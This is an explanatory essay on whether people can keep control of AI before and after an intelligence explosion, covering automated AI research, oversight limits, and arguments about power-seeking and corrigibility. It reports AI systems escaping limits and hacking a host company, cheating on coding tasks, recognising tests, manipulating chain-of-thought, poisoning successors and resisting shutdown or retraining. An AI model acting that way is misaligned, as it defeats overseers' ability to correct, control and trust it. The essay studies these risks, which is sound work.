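# Keeping control of AGI before and after an intelligence explosion

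## What an intelligence explosion is and what control would mean

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems taking over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This has not happened, but AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the present speed of progress to continue into a period when AI systems increasingly drive their own development. A joint statement reproduced by Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Its backers included the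 chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, warned in 1951 that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. He supposed that people might still keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

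Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, turned the worry into an argument. He had already made its core point in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*. Once a machine is good enough, he argued, people can have it design a better one, an "explosion" follows, and the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route in which engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.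 He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Because rival machines might come into conflict, he wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the widely quoted version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

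Most people who quote Good's passage stop before the proviso. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) both leave it out. James Barrat drew attention to the omission in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The omission is serious because it reduces the passage to a prediction about speed. The proviso makes the benefit depend on an unusual kind of control, in which the machine has to be docile when it arrives and then supply the method for keeping it that way. Good had no method of his own. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess "what principles they will devise".

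Good also changed his mind about how an intelligence explosion would end. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover.

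The passage's argument for an explosion has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better machine, we don't know how much better it will be or how long the next step will take. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the process could fade out. Whether it would is a question for growth models and data. Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

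### How AI research works and how the loop closes

Good pictured one machine redesigning itself, but AI development today looks more like running a large laboratory. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Its developers set those values by training the network, first to predict enormous quantities of text. The network then practises tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds, which is called reinforcement learning. Nobody writes the finished system by hand, so improving it mostly means finding better ways to train it.

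OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases, borrowed from Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The idea has to compete with others for computing time. Somebody then designs and codes a test, normally on a small model because a full-sized one costs far too much to train on a hunch. Somebody watches the run and fixes it when it crashes, and somebody judges whether the results would hold at a larger scale. Ideas that pass these steps go into a main training run, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months. The company's own staff often start working with the new model before the public can.

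The loop begins with that last step. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, separates the engineer's tasks (writing code, finding bugs, minding experiments) from the scientist's (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, choosing among ideas). AI systems took up the engineering first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting in short snippets of AI-written code to handing hours of work to agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. By mid-2026 those agents could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people and had begun to propose experiments, but they remained much weaker at judging which goals were worth pursuing. The loop closes when AI systems make those judgments too and each new system works on its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that one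 leading developer's computers could by then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop had quite different views of how much the last human tasks matter, and often talked past each other. In one view, each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the next, until human involvement drops towards zero. In another, automation starts the same way, but the gains become too small to feed further gains and progress levels off. Others expected people to remain closely involved, either because the slowest human step limits the pace of the whole process (Amdahl's law) or because research keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which its systems already do well, so research would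 keep speeding up even if they never became good at choosing problems.

The bottlenecks are partly good for control. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become one of them, because people cannot read code as fast as the AI systems write it. That review also gives people a chance to catch problems, but a company in a race has a strong reason to remove it.

### Three feedback loops

Developing better research methods is only one way AI can improve AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, which take different amounts of time to complete.

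In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and code, while the stock of chips stays the same. The main delay is training a new model, though some improvements to an existing model take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design and research work of semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC. New designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes many months. Davidson and colleagues estimate roughly a year, based on how quickly NVIDIA's sales have doubled. In the chip production loop, robots and AI systems build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials. A new chip factory takes years to build.

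They expect the software loop to start first, then chip design, then factories. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it. Chip design relies on specialist knowledge that passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and factories need robotics, which has advanced slowly. A software-driven explosion would therefore be the most sudden of the three. It would also concentrate power the most, among the owners of the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress had to wait for better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence because they are part of the supply chain. An explosion that needed new factories would also involve countries with a large industrial base, including China. The slower loops leave more time and involve more people who could object.

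### Rival meanings of recursive self-improvement

In much of the public argument, people use another phrase, recursive self-improvement (RSI), to mean several different things. A note by two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists the main meanings. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the phrase whenever AI systems help make better ones. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for cases where this feedback is strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Anthropic means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* has a still stricter definition, which requires a system to understand its own workings and edit them directly. This excludes an AI that trains another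 opaque network by ordinary research.

People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, depending on how they define it. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says a modest form has gone on for years, since researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. By Anthropic's definition, it has not started. In a paper on the economics of RSI, the two METR researchers and seven other economists chose not to use the term in a technical sense, to avoid confusion. The broad meaning (AI systems help to make better AI systems, which help more in turn) is still useful if writers say each time how much of the work the AI does. Human oversight can decline a lot before AI systems do this work fully autonomously, and a definition that requires full autonomy leaves out that period.

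Cunningham records that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use "singularity" to mean growth without bound, including a case in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Years of progress in a few months would be an intelligence explosion but not a singularity in this sense.

### AGI, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as a capable person. A superintelligence, such as Good's ultraintelligent machine, is far more capable than the best people at nearly all of that work. An intelligence explosion might begin before AGI exists. Toner and colleagues leave open whether the first systems able to automate AI research will be broadly capable or narrowly good at that job.

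Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Oversight means checking a system's work and conduct, whether by people or by other AI systems. Control is harder to define, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on loss of control for never defining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, people must be able to choose and revise their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts that do not work toward other goals.

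On this account, people can lose control of their affairs without any AI system gaining it, and with AI far short of superintelligence. That is right, but it also covers many ordinary failures. A narrower definition fits the problem of an intelligence explosion better. Control is people's ability to learn what AI systems are doing, to correct them and to stop them, and to have those decisions take effect. People have lost control when AI systems act against their wishes and they cannot correct or stop the systems, or can do so only by causing themselves extreme harm. Turing's power switch works only as long as people can do without the AI it turns off, and a country whose hospitals, payments and food deliveries ran on AI might not be able to.

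Alignment and control are separate properties. A badly aligned system may be quite harmless if people watch it closely and can shut it down. But even a well-aligned system may be impossible for anyone to stop, and safety then depends entirely on whether it really was well aligned and stays that way.

### Disobedience, loss of control and seizure of power

People often confuse three dangers. The mildest is an AI system that disobeys. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on a security test had broken out of their intended limits and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards. This was a failure of alignment and containment, but the company kept control because people found out and could still intervene.

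Loss of control in the strict sense begins when such an intervention no longer works. Chan and colleagues describe one form it could take, in which systems keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain and that act against human interests.

The third danger is that a few people could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues treat this separately, as an erosion of the checks within and between states and companies. Those checks work only while no actor is vastly better than the rest at thinking and carrying out plans. Rulers have also always needed the cooperation of large numbers of officials and soldiers, and a state that automated their work would need less of it.

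The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Better alignment makes a system less likely to disobey, but also more useful to a usurper. A central power to halt AI research guards against runaway systems, but a government could use it to slow every company except a favoured one, as Chan and colleagues mention. So when someone proposes that "people" should keep control, it matters which people they mean.

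### Two questions, and why the order of events matters

The two parts of Good's proviso, docility and keeping the machine under control, correspond to two questions. Can people secure control before AI transforms research and the economy? And could that control last afterwards, when AI systems are far more capable than the people trying to control them? The second depends heavily on the first. A superintelligence's advice on how to control it is useful only if the superintelligence is already trustworthy, and by then people may have no independent way to check. But securing control early does not guarantee that it will last, because people could control one generation of AI and still lose control of the generations it designs.

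Keeping control would require five conditions. The first automated researchers must be trustworthy, because they will shape what comes after them. Oversight must keep up with systems that work faster than people and in larger numbers. Warning must come early enough to act on, and someone must have the power to stop. Finally, there must be enough time to put all this in place. The window is the time that remains to do so. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace.

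How long the window for keeping control stays open depends on what happens first. Research inside the AI companies might speed up before much changes outside. Anthropic thinks this is plausible because, however fast research becomes, learning what a drug does over decades of use still takes decades, and elections cannot be held sooner than a constitution allows. Toner and colleagues think this lag could give governments time to respond. They also note that the acceleration might happen in secret, with outsiders noticing little until very capable systems were deployed. In this sequence, outsiders would get little warning, but society would not yet depend on the systems, so switching them off would cause comparatively little disruption.

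If the economy changes first, people get years of experience with AI systems that fail in visible ways, and laws and institutions have a chance to adjust. But people also come to rely on the systems, and each year of reliance makes stopping harder. Cunningham quotes a test that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed for telling gradual change from sudden change. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

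The order in which AI gains particular abilities also matters. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. But it might also learn to design viruses before anyone has adequate safeguards against misuse, and a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so work on them would have to begin before the acceleration starts.

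## Arguments about control while AI systems build their successors

During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do most of the work of designing and training their successors, and much of the checking. There are four arguments that this leads to a loss of control, none of which depends on a superintelligence existing at the start. The general reply to all four is that AI labour can also speed up safety research and oversight.

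### Less chance and less skill to find faults

People catch mistakes in research by checking the work and by having done enough research to sense when a result is wrong. Automation takes away their chances to check the work and, in time, their experience, so they get worse at finding faults as AI systems take over more of the research. Chan and colleagues describe this as losing both the "opportunities and expertise" needed to fix problems.

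*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much of the output of automated AI research people could read. Ten thousand AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about a hundred million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which Lermen assumed would double every seven months, the same thousand people could read only about a millionth after four years. The token speed is one NVIDIA reported for a single model on its Blackwell chips, and many agents would run more slowly. But even at a tenth of that speed, people could initially read only about a thousandth of the output.

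The loss of skill is harder to measure. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another who said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks are not enough to show a trend, but Lermen cites older research on automation in which people who watch a machine that works well gradually stop double-checking it, and there is no obvious reason AI researchers would be an exception.

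The reply is that nobody who runs a large laboratory reads everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that automated research could continue while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. AI reviewers could read what people don't. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them, which some very good engineers had missed, but not the other two thirds.

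Spot checks are better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. If people read a random one in ten thousand of the outputs, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one instance of a bad habit that shows up in ten thousand places, but only a 0.01% chance of seeing a decisive bad action that an AI system takes once. To find rare faults, people would depend on AI reviewers to tell them where to look, so those reviewers would have to be trustworthy.

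People are still involved in the work. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what researchers handed over. But several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems because agents now handle much of that, so people have lost one of the ordinary ways they learn what is going wrong.

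### A misaligned system can shape its successor

Whoever trains an AI system influences what it values. An AI system that writes the training code, makes up the practice problems, grades the answers and runs the safety tests has a great deal of this influence over the next model. If it is misaligned, the next model may be misaligned too, and would then have the same influence over its own successor. Chan and colleagues write that such a system could "poison" the development of its successors.

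An AI that helps build its successor might deliberately make it misaligned. A scheming AI, meaning one that strategically pursues a hidden objective, could weaken a safety test or alter the training code to make the next model loyal to it. An AI could also pass on a fault unintentionally. A model that has learned to please its graders may give high marks to pleasing answers when it grades its successor. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood with each generation.

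Like Good's selfish machine, though, a schemer would have its own alignment problem, which Carlsmith expects rogue AIs would eventually have to solve for themselves. If there is no known way to give a more capable system a chosen set of aims, a schemer would lack one too, so it could pass its aims to its successor less reliably. People would still be at risk, because the successor could be misaligned in some new way.

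A better reply is that a well-aligned system would have the same influence and could use it to make its successor more trustworthy than itself. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the region where this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". Systems inside it are aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation improves the next, so the first one need not be perfect. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to get into. If the basin is real, successors need not become less trustworthy with each generation, and a great deal depends on the first system. Experiments on what successors inherit have only begun to test this.

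### Capability research is easier to score

AI systems improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check quickly and reliably. Much of the research that makes AI more capable consists of such tasks, but much alignment research does not. Automation should therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research, and AI would become powerful faster than researchers learn to make it safe.

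Lermen gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems on which the best scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that companies could train AI directly on small AI research tasks, such as getting a tiny model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. In tasks like this, researchers can see partial progress, which is often impossible in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add up.

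Nobody has a comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. A model may also recognize an alignment test and behave well because of it. Lermen cites an examination of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that found signs the model knew it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen overstates the contrast with capability tests by saying that models cannot fake high performance on them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. But someone can usually find out whether a program works, so capability is still easier to test than alignment.

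In reply, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. People can evaluate "number-go-up" research by checking whether a metric improves. Normal science takes more judgement, but people can check it against experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of evaluating it. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, only by thinking about it, and their record there is much weaker. A lot of alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers on one safety problem with a numerical score, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

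Two further points count against the argument. Customers also want AI that does hard-to-evaluate work well, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem. And Redwood expects extra labour, relative to extra computing power, to help safety work more than capability work. If so, safety work should gain ground as AI makes labour abundant while chips stay scarce. But both effects could come too late. Carlsmith warns that the general solution might arrive well into an intelligence explosion, after much of the time for alignment research has gone. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki concedes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

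### Larger jumps leave no time to learn

Engineers learn much of what they know about safety from small failures. This works when the next version resembles the last one and there is time to change it. An intelligence explosion could remove both conditions, so the first failure of a new kind could come in a system that can already resist correction. Developers can now return to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen argues that it is unclear whether any of these options would remain if a strongly superhuman system misrepresented its intentions and prevented its own replacement.

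Greenblatt's median estimate is that once AI matches the top human experts at AI research, AI will make four or five years of progress in a single year. Roughly five years of progress separate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from Anthropic's Mythos 5. At that pace, safety researchers would have about a year to learn as much as they learned from all the models in between.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why the usual way science corrects its mistakes might not help with AI safety. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. That mistake did little harm, but if researchers wrongly believe a powerful AI is safe, they may discover their mistake only by releasing it.

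But fast progress does not have to come in large jumps. A developer could make five years' progress in two big steps or in fifty small ones, and with small steps each new system would be similar to one that people have already studied. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can improve one model repeatedly after its main training run, which would allow small steps. AI systems doing safety research would also think quickly. Redwood suggests that systems no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, so they could do two and a half years of thinking in a month. Experiments that need long training runs would not speed up as much, and neither would company boards or parliaments. The reply therefore works well for lessons that AI can learn and apply by itself, but less well for lessons that people have to learn.

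### The case for handing alignment research to AI

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, and in the other, it speeds up safety work. If the capability loop runs at machine speed while a few people, working much more slowly, do all the safety work, Carlsmith expects disaster unless the safety problem is easy or somebody holds capabilities back.

Carlsmith's proposed solution is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. It might be much easier, so people who can't align a superintelligence themselves may still be able to build AI that can.

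People might still evaluate the research even when the AI is better at it than they are. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe and good. Redwood has analyzed that further step, which it calls deference, where AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Redwood considers rushed deference hugely risky and would much prefer more time. If a developer has no more time, Redwood recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to check.

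For any of this to work, a good deal must already be true of the first automated researchers:

- They are not scheming. Otherwise people would have to get good research out of systems that are working against them, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary".
- They have good judgement on confusing conceptual questions, as well as skill at writing code and running experiments.
- They do their honest best on work that nobody can mark. Making the next generation trustworthy is work of this kind.
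- They accept correction from people, and they build the same willingness into their successors.

Handing a task to an imperfect AI still makes the task safer if the AI is both more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. Human researchers also make mistakes, leak secrets and want their colleagues' approval. Capability is easier to establish than trustworthiness. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the records of research projects completed after the agents' training data ends, and measuring how well they continue the work. But a system can pass that kind of test and still behave differently once it has real power.

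The first researchers also need time. Redwood guesses that, given a good start, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month. This is one group's judgement, and most of the problem is getting the good start it assumes.

### The case against

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if no AI system is scheming. In their account, Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, the evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming.

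Two parts of that assessment are matters of judgement that people often get wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would do catastrophic harm by giving it the chance, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to decide how much the results mean. They also have to combine many results that may all depend on the same assumption, even though such results can look the same as independent ones. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false in a way that makes them all wrong, the chance is at least 5%.

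Human alignment research also has this weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make it worse. Training rewards AI for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that judges miss. Some will be mistakes no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Reviewers with too many papers check each one less carefully. Eventually, the arguments may be too strange for people to follow.

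Their paper doesn't estimate how often such errors would go unnoticed, so it shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely. It also considers two remedies. Developers could train AI on similar tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill to carry over, or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate until a person need only settle one disputed point. Neither remedy is ready. Developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over to tasks that nobody can mark, and current methods of splitting up a judgement don't explain how to combine the pieces when they are correlated. Carlsmith knows of most of these difficulties but is more hopeful. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would learn from a great deal of checkable research how to check the rest.

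### Is giving up oversight the plan?

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that AI companies intend to hand AI development over to AI systems, even though one might expect them to watch their next models more closely after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies want to run more agents than people have the attention to supervise, Piper writes. People would read AI-written reports on the next generation of models, and each new report would arrive before they had finished the last. A report might tell them that two years' work had taken two weeks, and they would not be sure they trusted the AI that wrote it. Piper believes that the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan.

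Piper expects all this by next spring, earlier than OpenAI's published target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a statement quoted by Fortune, OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Pachocki writes that the real challenge is to automate research while keeping people part of the process. The plan is to have the automated researcher work on alignment, build evidence of safety step by step, and slow down when confidence is too low. In Anthropic's view, if AI systems come to build their own successors, people would shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI.

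These answers only partly contradict Piper. They keep the large decisions for people, but Piper is talking about the knowledge on which people would base them. An executive who can cancel a release but knows about the model only from reports that the previous model wrote has no independent way to tell when to cancel. Pachocki acknowledges that this knowledge is shaky. OpenAI mainly checks models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, and its own tests indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki adds that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

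Piper is right that the companies plan to supervise much less of the research directly. That doesn't mean they plan to lose control, because AI reviewers might notice more than tired people do. But the companies haven't shown that AI reviewers can do this, and Redwood acknowledges that its version of full deference has no safeguard that would still hold if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned, so people would keep final authority only as long as the AI accepted it.

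### Fifty generations

A small risk of losing alignment at each step can become a large one over many steps. Suppose the first automated researchers are well aligned, and each generation has a 99% chance of passing good alignment on to the next. If the steps are independent and nobody repairs a failure, the chance that good alignment survives *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten steps and 61% after fifty. For a 95% chance after fifty steps, the risk of failure at each step would have to be about one in a thousand.

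The number fifty is arbitrary, and 0.99 is not a measured value. The example is useful for showing how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that good alignment reaches generation fifty |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds with probability 0.99, with no correction | 0.61 |
| Checks catch and fix nine in ten failures before the new system takes over | 0.95 |
| A misaligned line has a one-in-ten chance of repair at each later step | 0.91 |
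| The risk of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each step | 0.91 |
| The risk of failure starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth with each step | 0.12 |
| A single shared fault, with a 1% chance of existing, ruins every step or none | 0.99 |

Correction greatly improves the outcome, and it is better to correct early. With later repair, generation fifty is probably fine, but there is still a 39% chance that at least one generation went wrong, and it may have done lasting harm before the repair. The rows with a changing risk correspond to Redwood's hope that each generation improves the next and Anthropic's fear that misalignment compounds. Both cases start with the same 1% risk, so testing only the first generation could not distinguish them.

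Shared faults can raise or lower the chance that every step succeeds. If the steps succeed or fail together, fifty of them are hardly riskier than one, which is why the last row looks so good. But if the checkers descend from the same model as the builders and miss exactly the failures the builders make, the 0.95 falls back to 0.61, however many copies of the same checker are added. And if there is a one-in-ten chance that the whole approach to alignment stops working beyond human ability, no amount of checking by that approach can raise the total above 0.9.

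Taking fewer steps is not necessarily safer. Two large jumps create fewer opportunities for a fault to enter than fifty small ones, but each large jump takes the developer further from any system that people have studied, so its chance of success would presumably be well below 0.99.

### The five conditions

The calculation assumes that the first automated researchers are well aligned. If they are misaligned, they have nothing good to pass on to their successors, and the systems responsible for fixing the problem also have it. Control therefore requires that these first researchers be trustworthy, and people need evidence of this that does not come only from the systems themselves.

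Keeping control also requires oversight, because a 1% risk per step is too high if errors go uncorrected. That oversight has to grow with the amount of AI work, cover tasks that are hard to grade, and come from people or systems that do not share the builders' blind spots.

Nobody will know the true figure to use in place of 0.99, or whether it is getting better or worse. People can learn about it only from faults that appear while the systems are still weak enough to correct, so timely warning is a separate condition for keeping control. Lermen describes how that warning could fail if a misaligned system gets into the monitoring tools, which then understate how fast capabilities are growing and overstate how fast alignment is improving.

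Finding a fault in an AI system helps only if someone can stop the system from building its successor, even while rivals continue. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which leaves open what it would do if they didn't.

The last condition is enough time to test the first AI researchers, build independent checks and agree on who may order a halt. How much time is enough depends on the other conditions. Very trustworthy AI researchers would need less time for supervision, and a developer with a strong power to stop the process can gain time by using it. A developer who cannot stop has to meet the other conditions before the handover begins.

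## Arguments about control once AI systems far exceed people

After an intelligence explosion, some AI systems would be far better than people at science, planning and persuasion. The argument that people would then lose control requires both that such systems could defeat attempts to control them and that they would have a reason to try. A chess program can beat any human player, but people don't fear losing control to it, because it has no goals outside the game.

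### A stronger player

MIRI's *The Problem* borrows a chess comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone playing Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can be sure of losing without knowing how, since a person who could foresee its moves could play as well as it does. Overseers of a superintelligence would have a similar problem, because they can guard only against the lines of attack they think of. MIRI expects that they could list a hundred and still miss most of the possible ones.

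MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at the very least, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do about 200 years of thinking in a week. If their overseers took one day to notice a problem, the scientists would have had 27 years to prepare for that. MIRI grants that experiments and construction would speed up far less, but expects fast thinkers to work around this with careful plans and few tests, as the designers of space probes do.

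Chess is a misleading comparison in one way, because both players start with equal forces. Even Stockfish would lose to a competent player if it had only a king and pawns. People would start with nearly all the land, factories and weapons, so the outcome depends largely on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, and on how much people hand over to AI systems. They will probably hand over a good deal because, as MIRI points out, a superintelligence buried deep underground without a network connection might be harmless but would be no use to anyone.

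### Why most aims favour resisting correction

The usual argument about motives comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a system would not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. He also argues that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. An agent that wants to achieve something in the future can usually do more about it if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. It also has a reason to protect its present goals, because a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Bostrom considers protecting goals more basic than survival, since software can copy itself and may not care which copy continues.

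In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare changing an AI's goals to giving you a pill that would make you enjoy murder. You would refuse it, however happy it might make you later. A misaligned AI would likewise have reason to resist a developer who wants to retrain or replace it, and the more misaligned it is, the more both sides have at stake.

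In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but thinks this argument proves much less than people take it to. Money is also useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

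In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the general claim mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other moves keep more states within reach. They proved that if you shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. For example, if shutdown is one of ten possible end states, it has the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements.

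Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most arrangements now favour Dreamland. So either designers could easily get agents to enter Dreamland, where they would be harmless, or counting arrangements is little guide to what an agent would do. The second seems right, because training doesn't assign goals at random, and an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of how many others it might have had.

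That is a good objection to the theorem, but control can fail well short of the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. A system with only a mild preference for staying on could escape correction if it had an easy way to stay on that hurt nobody. And in Thorstad's bank robbery example, scruples are what prevent the robbery, so an AI system would need equally reliable scruples. As evidence that a system might have them, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can know the right answer and still not act on it. Claude Opus 4.7 could presumably explain what is wrong with cheating, yet it often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks.

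Bostrom also lists exceptions in which an agent would willingly change its goals. For example, it might do so to make its promises believable, or because one of its goals is about what its goals should be. The second exception allows for a system that doesn't resist correction because it wants people to be able to correct it.

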